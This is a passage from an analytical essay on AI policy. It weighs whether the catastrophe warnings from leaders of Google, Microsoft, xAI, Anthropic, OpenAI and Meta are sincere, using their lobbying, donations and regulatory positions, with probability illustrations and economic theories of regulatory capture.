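None of this shows what Hassabis himself believes. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, runs its policy work, and Pichai, who did not sign the 2023 statement, ranks above both men. Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in about $403 billion in 2025, mostly from advertising, and its lobbyists also handle search, YouTube, cloud computing and antitrust cases. Google may put the interests of these businesses ahead of a warning from the head of its AI laboratory. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that Google had rejected DeepMind's long effort to gain more independence.

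Outsiders cannot tell whether Hassabis argued for stricter rules within Google and lost, or never argued for them. He runs the division that builds Google's most capable models, and he co-wrote the February 2025 post announcing AI principles that dropped Google's pledge not to build AI for weapons. He was senior enough to criticize the moratorium openly, as Amodei did, but there is no public record that he did.

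The lobbying is therefore better evidence about Google than about Hassabis. It suggests his warnings have not led Google to ask for binding limits on its own models. If he gained more influence over the company's lobbying, Google might start supporting federal rules that other large companies oppose, such as one letting the government block a model's release.

Some Google employees have taken a different side with their own money. Brad Carson of Public First Action said the group had received donations from employees of Google and DeepMind, according to a CNBC article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. The group doesn't name its donors, so it isn't public how many employees gave or how much.

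### Microsoft before and after the moratorium

In May 2023 Smith published a plan under which the government would license both the developers of the most capable models and the data centers that run them. Days later, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and its chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, signed the statement on extinction. Under Smith's plan, the government could have stopped Microsoft from training a model by refusing it a license, a power that no state law now provides.

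Two years later, the ten-year moratorium was a top priority for Microsoft, Bloomberg Government reported, but the company left it to the trade group INCOMPAS to argue for it publicly.

Horvitz disagreed publicly in June 2025, while the Senate was still considering the clause. He told a meeting of AI researchers that scientists should explain to the government that having no regulation "is going to hold us back", The Guardian reported. He argued that guidance and regulation could help the field advance. His remark shows that a company's lobbying can be a poor guide to what its scientists think. It also shows that a senior person at a large company can criticize a policy its lobbyists want, so silence at other companies is a little more informative.

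Microsoft's position since the Senate vote is less clear than its role in the campaign before it. Its trade associations kept asking for preemption, and one of them, the Information Technology Industry Council, praised the House draft in June 2026. That draft would have required outside audits, so the council's praise was not a call for no rules. Microsoft is not among the large donors to Leading the Future. Reuters did not list it among the six companies that agreed in December 2026 to hire outside auditors, but that does not show that Microsoft refused.

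Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said in December 2025 that the company would stop developing any system that might escape human control. Microsoft itself would decide whether the danger was real, whereas a government agency could have enforced a similar commitment under Smith's 2023 plan.

Microsoft also has less need to lobby publicly than its size suggests. It owned about 27 percent of OpenAI after OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring, so it profits if OpenAI wins lighter rules. The stake does not show that Microsoft directs OpenAI's lobbying, and neither company has said that they coordinate it.

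### xAI and Elon Musk

Musk said in 2014 that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. In March 2023 he incorporated xAI and signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest. Critics saw the letter as an attempt to catch up, and a pause would have helped xAI, which had not yet trained a model.

Musk's support for SB 1047 is harder to dismiss. On August 26, 2024, he wrote on X that it was a "tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. By then xAI was building a cluster of 100,000 chips in Memphis and would have had to comply with the bill if it trained a model expensive enough to be covered. Musk was also suing OpenAI and may have wanted to see it burdened. A single post took little effort, but he was supporting a bill that would have applied to his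 own company and had a real chance of passing.

Since then xAI has sued California over its rule on disclosing training data, Colorado over its act on algorithmic discrimination, and Minnesota over its ban on tools that make fake nude images. None of these laws is about catastrophic risk, so Musk can oppose all three without contradicting his position on SB 1047. He has long distinguished between the danger of AI destroying humanity and what he sees as political bias in AI models.

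The EU's AI code of practice has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. In July 2025, xAI agreed to sign only the safety and security chapter, which covers the most severe risks, and said other parts of the code would harm innovation. Meta did not sign any of the chapters.

But xAI handled its own models less carefully than Musk's warnings would suggest. The company missed its own May 2025 deadline for a final safety framework and did not publish one until August. In July it released its Grok 4 model without the safety report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic usually publish, though a short one followed. The compelled-speech claim in its Colorado suit could also weaken transparency laws like SB 53.

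Musk also seems to have stopped supporting specific safety laws. He endorsed SB 1047, but there is no public record of him endorsing SB 53, which required much less of developers. In June 2025, he repeatedly attacked the budget bill, which still contained the moratorium. His complaint was the bill's cost, although the moratorium would have made a law like SB 1047 unenforceable.

xAI had far more to lose commercially in 2026 than in 2024, which explains some of this. It had merged with X and then become part of SpaceX, and it had won a Defense Department contract. Each lawsuit protected a business interest. Disclosing training data could help competitors, and Colorado's act could have exposed xAI to penalties for its models' outputs. Minnesota's ban followed an international scandal in early 2026 over sexualized images that Grok had made of real people.

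But commercial interest does not fully explain the difference between 2024 and 2026. When Musk backed SB 1047, xAI was already training large models and, as a company worth billions of dollars, had good reason to fear the bill. Politics had also changed. Musk spent more than $250 million of his own money helping to elect Trump and other Republicans in 2024, then worked in an administration that opposed state AI laws. He might have avoided endorsing SB 53 to protect his relationship with the administration, or because he thought the bill too weak to matter.

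Musk's political donations are also separate from xAI's conduct. His 2024 donations went to a general Republican campaign, and neither he nor xAI is among the large donors to Leading the Future. Employees of X have donated to Public First Action, according to Carson.

Musk was still warning in public in September 2026, when he backed the call to slow down. But that call committed xAI to nothing unless other developers or the government acted, and SpaceX's voluntary commitments under the White House Accord carry no legal penalty. His response to the FRONTIER Act or a similar bill, which could let the government stop xAI from releasing a model, would better show whether he still applies his warnings to his own company.

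## What political spending shows about each firm's warnings

A company's political spending is evidence of whether it means its leader's warnings only if a company that did not mean them would have spent differently. OpenAI wrote in its June 2026 statement that its policy views "should be judged by what we say and do publicly". That standard is fair for all six large developers, and Anthropic meets it best, though it has not yet had to give anything up for its most demanding proposal.

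A leader can sincerely fear that AI will cause a catastrophe and still not want anyone to limit their own company, so political conduct is poor evidence of what a leader privately believes. It is better evidence of whether the leader would accept rules that could slow, restrict or stop the firm's own work.

### Four questions

Four questions help to separate acts that are real evidence from acts that only look like it:

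- Would the rule bind the firm itself? Export controls on chips, for example, restrict chipmakers and their foreign customers, so an American AI developer that supports them has not accepted a limit on its own models.
- Did backing the rule cost the firm anything? Delays, lost sales and angry officials count as costs along with money.
- Did the company act, or a person connected with it? An executive's gift shows what the executive wants. It is evidence about the company to the extent that the executive sets its policy.
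- Does self-interest predict the same act? Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder rejects the warnings, is a useful comparison. If an investor with no fear of catastrophe would do the same thing, the act reveals very little about fear.

The question about self-interest matters most, because a firm can do well on the other three questions for purely commercial reasons. A large developer might spend its own money to help pass an audit law that binds it, if the law would hurt smaller competitors more.

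### How much one act should change the estimate

A calculation with hypothetical numbers shows why self-interest matters. Suppose 100 companies have warned of a catastrophe, and 50 of them intend the warning to bind themselves. When a safety rule comes before Congress, 40 of those 50 back it, and so do 20 of the other 50. Of the 60 companies that backed the rule, 40 intend their warning to bind themselves, so the probability that any one of the 60 does has risen from one half to two thirds.

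Now suppose the rule would also be good for business, so that 40 of the 50 companies that don't mean their warning back it too. Eighty companies have backed the rule, 40 of them mean their warning, and the probability is still one half. The general formula is:

odds after the act = odds before the act × (chance of the act if the firm means its warning ÷ chance of the act if it doesn't)

In the first case, a company that means its warning is twice as likely to act this way as one that doesn't, so even odds that the company means it become two to one. In the second case, both kinds of company are equally likely to act this way, so the odds stay the same. A skeptic who started with a 10 percent probability that the company meant its warning, rather than even odds, would reach only about 18 percent in the first case.

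Not backing the rule can also be evidence. In the first case, 40 companies did not back it, and only 10 of them mean their warning, so the probability that such a company means its warning falls to one quarter. But silence is weak evidence when few companies would speak up. If only four of the 50 companies that mean their warning would ever have backed the rule, and two of the other 50, then a company's silence lowers the probability from 50 percent to about 49 percent. This is a reason not to infer much from the fact that most executives have not criticized their own companies' lobbying.

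If there is a 50% chance that a company means its warning, two independent political acts, each twice as likely from a sincere company as from an insincere one, would raise that chance to 80%. But political acts are rarely independent. Anthropic's proposal for a federal law and its donations to Public First Action probably both follow from one decision to seek stricter regulation, so counting them separately would overstate the evidence that Anthropic means its warnings.

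Nobody can measure these probabilities for real companies. The calculation still helps rank acts, and it shows that spending a large sum of money is not necessarily strong evidence.

### Lobbying totals and revenue

The table compares federal lobbying with revenue. Most of the 2025 lobbying totals come from *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* by Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. Anthropic's 2025 total is the sum of the quarterly filings listed by LegiList, using the amended figure for the second quarter. The 2026 figures for Meta and Alphabet combine Fortune (2026) with Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). The other three companies' 2026 figures are from the Financial Times, as reported in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. The revenue figures for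 OpenAI and Anthropic are press estimates, and Microsoft's is for its fiscal year ending in June 2025.

| Company | Federal lobbying, 2025 | Federal lobbying, January to June 2026 | Revenue, 2025 | 2025 lobbying per $1,000 of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.29 million | About $13 million | $201 billion | 13 cents |
| Alphabet (Google) | $16.62 million | About $9.4 million | $403 billion | 4 cents |
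| Microsoft | $10.1 million | About $5 million | $282 billion | 4 cents |
| Anthropic | $3.13 million | $3.53 million | About $4.5 billion | 70 cents |
| OpenAI | $2.99 million | $2.22 million | About $13 billion | 23 cents |

xAI is missing because its lobbying is hard to separate from that of its sister companies. X, the social network that merged with xAI in 2025, spent $720,000 that year according to Issue One, and SpaceX, which now owns both, also lobbies on rockets and satellites.

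Meta spent more on lobbying in 2025 than any other company in any industry, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. It still led the other big technology companies in the third quarter of 2026, when it spent $5.9 million (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI spend far less, but their spending is growing faster. Both set spending records in the first quarter of 2026 (Axios, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*, 2026), and by July Anthropic had spent more than in all of 2025.

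Published counts of lobbying spending differ. Bloomberg put Alphabet's 2025 total at $13.1 million and Microsoft's at $9.36 million, both lower than Issue One's totals. The Financial Times reported about $6.5 million for Google in the first half of 2026, compared with the table's $9.4 million for Alphabet. The counts probably treat subsidiaries and outside lobbying firms differently. Later figures also differ. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 23 percent more than in the second. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but Issue One's figures for the same companies add up to only $4.4 million. Each group's figures can show a trend, but the two sets should not be combined.

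The totals also don't show what each company asked for. Anthropic's (2026) report for the first quarter of 2026 lists chip exports, energy, military procurement, children's online safety and "Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards", among other subjects. Its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter lists more than a dozen bills, several of them on chip exports, military AI or jobs. Neither report mentions preemption or state AI laws, though the general headings could cover them. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the $3.53 million went toward lobbying on rules that would bind Anthropic and how much toward rules for its competitors.

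Anthropic has funded the side that favors regulation, so Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI was exaggerating when he told Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". The article that quotes him also notes that companies' positions differ. Lobbying totals alone would not show that he was exaggerating.

Spending remains small relative to revenue even when political donations are included. Meta's lobbying and its $65 million for state committees came to about $91 million in 2025, or 45 cents per $1,000 of revenue. Google's total would stay below 10 cents per $1,000 even if we added its $3.5 million in California lobbying and assumed it funded all of the $17 million that California Leads spent in 2026.

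What OpenAI's political spending shows depends on whether donations from its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, count as company money. OpenAI has given nothing to super PACs and says it has no employee-funded PAC. Including the couple's $25 million would raise OpenAI's 2025 spending from 23 cents per $1,000 of revenue to about $2.15.

Anthropic gave the most relative to its size. Its two gifts to Public First Action total $40 million, almost 0.9 percent of its estimated 2025 revenue. The true share is smaller because Anthropic made both gifts in 2026, after its revenue had grown. The Campaign Legal Center reported in September that investors valued Anthropic and OpenAI at close to $1 trillion each, and $40 million is about 0.004 percent of that.

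None of these sums would stop a company from hiring researchers or training a model, so their size is weak evidence that a warning is sincere. A $40 million gift would cost Anthropic the same whether or not its chief executive, Dario Amodei, believed his own warnings. The gift would work as a costly signal only if an insincere company found it less worthwhile, which depends on what the company expects to gain from the rules it is paying to promote.

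### The six developers compared

The table applies the four questions to acts by each developer or its leaders. Where a firm's record is mixed, the table includes one act on each side.

| Firm and act | Would the rule bind the firm? | What did it cost the firm? | Who acted? | Does self-interest predict it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: the Brockmans' $25 million for Leading the Future, 2025 | No; the network wanted to preempt state laws | No company money, but a staff protest | Its president and his wife | Yes; OpenAI also wanted preemption |
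| OpenAI: support for Illinois's audit law, 2026 | Yes; it must hire an outside auditor | Little; the bill passed almost unanimously | The company | Mostly; its staff objected to its earlier positions |
| Anthropic: gifts to Public First Action, 2026 | Yes, if the group gets the rules it wants | $40 million and more conflict with the White House | The company | Partly; the rules could also burden rivals |
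| Anthropic: proposal for a 60- to 90-day wait before a new model helps build the next, 2026 | Yes; it would slow the company's research | Nothing unless it becomes law | Its chief executive | Hardly; the wait would slow leading developers most |
| Meta: state election committees, 2025 | No; Meta wanted fewer state technology rules | $65 million, of which the committees returned $25 million in 2026 | The company | Yes; it also sought help on other issues |
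| Google: request for preemption, 2025 | Only through a national framework, and it wanted no liability for misuse | Ordinary lobbying costs | The company | Yes |
| Google: support for a slowdown, 2026 | Only if other developers joined | Nothing so far | Demis Hassabis, head of its AI laboratory | Partly; a joint slowdown would also hold back rivals |
| Microsoft: support for the ten-year moratorium, 2025 | No; it would have blocked state rules | Little; a trade group argued for it in public | The company | Yes |
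| xAI: support for California's SB 1047, 2024 | Yes, if xAI trained an expensive enough model | One post, but with a real risk of new duties | Its founder, Elon Musk | Partly; the bill would also have burdened OpenAI |
| xAI: lawsuits against three states, 2025–2026 | No; it wanted to block the laws | Legal fees | The company | Yes; each law threatened its business |

Self-interest explains the waiting period least, but so far Amodei has only proposed it. The $40 million is more than a proposal, but it fits a commercial motive better. Amodei also kept asking for the government to have the power to block models after export controls had led Anthropic to withdraw two of its own in June 2026. A company that saw regulation only as a way to hurt competitors would probably have lost interest by then. However, Amodei wants a law, and a law with hearings and appeals might protect Anthropic from having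 to withdraw models so suddenly.

OpenAI accepted more limits in 2026 than in 2025, but it did so when its staff were protesting, state laws already required much of the same work, and voters were turning against the industry. A developer that did not mean its warnings could easily have made the same choices.

Most of the warnings from Google and xAI come from Hassabis and Musk personally, while the companies carry out the political activity. Hassabis can be sincere even as Google's lobbyists protect its other businesses. Musk has less of an excuse because he controls xAI, though none of its lawsuits challenges a law on catastrophic risk.

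Microsoft's support for the moratorium should lower the estimate, because the moratorium included no federal rule to replace the state laws. A company that wanted to be bound by its 2023 warning would have been less likely to support it. If such a company were half as likely to do so as one that didn't, a one-in-two estimate would fall to one in three. The factor of one half is also only an illustration, and Microsoft may have expected Congress to pass a federal law later. Meta has issued few warnings that its spending could contradict.

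### Wanting a rule for everyone but refusing to stop alone

Critics often ask why a leader who fears catastrophe doesn't stop. One answer is that stopping alone might achieve nothing. As an illustration, suppose four developers each add two percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, for a total of 8 percent. If one stops, the risk falls to 6 percent at best. If its researchers and customers move to the other three, the risk may hardly fall, and the company that cared most about safety has lost its influence. A law that stopped all four would remove the whole 8 percent, so the same leader could refuse to stop alone and sincerely want the law.

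Anthropic made this argument against stopping alone when it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Refusing to pause alone doesn't prove whether a company is sincere, since an indifferent company would also keep going. A sincere leader should push harder for a rule that binds every company, especially when it has a chance of passing. Amodei pushed for such a rule during much of 2026. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, although the bill would have covered its main American rivals too, so the fear of stopping alone does not explain its opposition.

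The argument also doesn't justify skipping precautions that would barely weaken a company's competitive position. A developer can publish a safety report or tell the government about a serious incident without falling behind its competitors. xAI's leading competitors usually published safety reports, so fear of falling behind could not have been why it released Grok 4 without one.

### Preferring one federal rule

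A leader who takes the danger seriously could also prefer a federal rule to state rules. The federal government has classified intelligence and weapons experts that no state can match, and one strong law would cover a developer wherever it moved. But a company that cared only about compliance costs would support preemption too, so a general preference for federal law should barely change an estimate of whether a firm's warnings are sincere.

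The terms on which a firm would accept federal preemption are more informative. A leader who worries about catastrophe should care what replaces the state laws and should not want a gap before the new rules take effect. Support for the 2025 moratorium is inconsistent with that worry. Anthropic's stated position is consistent with it, since the company would leave states "full authority to legislate" until a strong federal law exists.

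OpenAI's blueprint is harder to judge. It would copy the state laws into a federal one and keep their main duties, but Khan finds that it specifies preemption far more fully than the tests and institutions that are supposed to follow. Experts have no agreed way to measure two of the dangers it covers, loss of control and AI systems that speed up their own development. Under the blueprint, the federal government would work out those methods later with the companies it is supposed to test, so the gap between state and federal rules could last for years.

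Tech Oversight, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, lists Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among companies that want "blanket AI preemption". That description was too broad for OpenAI by June 2026, when the company proposed to preempt only state laws on the same severe risks. Treating every call for a federal law as opposition to regulation makes it harder to see when a company changes its position.

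### Raising rivals' costs

A company may support a rule that costs it money because the rule costs its competitors more. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman set out this theory in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). Competitors whose costs rise usually charge more or produce less, so the company can raise its own prices or win some of their customers. It gains if the price it can charge rises by more than its own average cost. Unlike a price war, this strategy can be profitable from the start and doesn't require driving anyone out of business.

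In an older example from American coal mining, large mechanized mines could gain from a high industry-wide wage because smaller mines needed more workers for each ton of coal. The large mines paid the higher wage too, but it added less to their cost per ton.

A hypothetical audit law might cost a leading AI developer $20 million a year. If the law also preserved $50 million of the leader's profit by delaying a new competitor, the leader would gain $30 million overall. A self-interested leader would therefore support the law despite having to comply with it. Earle (2026), in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, quotes James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat who studies technology policy: "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors".

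This is the economic basis for accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture, and it applies to other firms too. OpenAI says its blueprint should not lock in today's industry structure, but Khan points out that the audits and federal evaluations would impose a cost on start-ups trying to become frontier developers. The size of that cost depends on the threshold and on who pays, and the blueprint specifies neither.

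Some of Anthropic's proposals could hurt larger rivals too. Anthropic wants fines to scale with a developer's global annual revenue. At an illustrative rate of 1 percent of 2025 revenue, Alphabet would pay about $4 billion and Anthropic $45 million for the same violation. Scaling fines this way is reasonable because a fine that would deter Anthropic might not deter Google. But it also means a rule can apply to the company that proposed it and still cost a rival about 90 times as much.

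The theory that strict rules mainly protect established companies has trouble explaining the industry as a whole. Google and Microsoft can afford almost any compliance cost, so under this theory they should have been the keenest supporters of strict rules. Instead they asked for preemption, perhaps because they worried that strict AI rules would spread to their other products, or because they wanted to stay on good terms with the administration. Since an interest in raising rivals' costs does not always lead a large developer to support regulation, Anthropic's support needs an additional explanation, which could be a sincere fear of catastrophe or the commercial value of a reputation for safety.

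### Bootleggers and Baptists

People can also support the same law for different reasons. The economist Bruce Yandle named this pattern in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because the laws closed their legal competitors for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, and the bootleggers could quietly help politicians who did.

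An AI safety law could attract support out of both principle and self-interest. Some of the Anthropic employees who gave to the Public First PAC may have done so because they feared a catastrophe, while an investor in the company might like the same law because it kept out competitors. One person could have both motives, particularly an employee who owns shares. Preemption has a similar coalition. Start-ups that can't afford lawyers make the sympathetic argument about a patchwork of state laws, and wealthy investors supply most of the money.

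A law that fits this pattern can still be good. Closing bars on Sunday could reduce drunkenness even if bootleggers profited. But the details of such a law are worth examining, because commercial interests can shape them in harmful ways. In 1977, Congress amended the Clean Air Act, which led regulators to require pollution scrubbers on new coal plants, even those that could have burned cleaner coal instead. Environmental groups wanted less pollution, while producers of high-sulfur coal wanted to keep their customers, which the scrubbers let them do.

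The equivalent in an AI law would be a clause that mainly benefits the company that wants it and does little for safety. The liability shield in Illinois's SB 3444, which OpenAI supported before withdrawing its support, came close. OpenAI's blueprint has a smaller gap of this kind. Khan notes that a developer would write its own safety framework, write the report on it and decide what to redact, while the auditor would check compliance but not whether the report was complete. Anthropic's framework would have an outside evaluator judge the redactions, but it also asks developers and the government to share reports of distillation by competitors. That could protect Anthropic's sales as much as safety, though copying a dangerous model is also a real risk.

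### Acts that would separate the explanations

Many of the acts so far fit several explanations at once. A few others would be much more likely from a leader who wanted the warning to bind the firm:

- Lobbying for a bill that would delay the firm's own next model. Amodei has proposed such a delay. The stronger evidence would be Anthropic's lobbyists pressing Congress for it and refusing to trade it away for something else. If a delay pushed back a model that would bring in $500 million a month, then a single month would cost the company more than 12 times its gifts to Public First Action. Those figures are illustrative, but the real cost could easily be larger than any donation.
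- Supporting a government power to stop a model on the government's own judgment. Anthropic suggests that lawmakers could start with a lighter approach, and OpenAI's blueprint leaves the decision to the developer. Open support for the emergency power in the FRONTIER Act would go further than either proposal.
- Asking Congress to keep each state duty in force until the matching federal duty begins. A developer that wanted a period without rules would oppose this.
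- Refusing protection from lawsuits even when a bill offers it. A developer that expects its models to be dangerous has more to lose from liability than one that thinks catastrophe is a fantasy, so this is a costly position for a company that believes its own warnings. It would show a willingness to accept responsibility, but a company that expected no disaster could also take this position at little cost.
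- Signing an enforceable promise to slow down if named competitors do the same. A conditional promise answers the objection that stopping alone is useless, because it has no effect until the others join. Altman, Hassabis and Musk supported Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026 without making one. Such an agreement among competitors might break antitrust law, so the companies could need Congress's permission first. Lobbying for that permission would itself be evidence.

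Timing can make any of these acts more or less convincing. A call for a pause is more convincing from a company that is ahead and expects to release a better model soon than from one still catching up, as xAI was in 2023.
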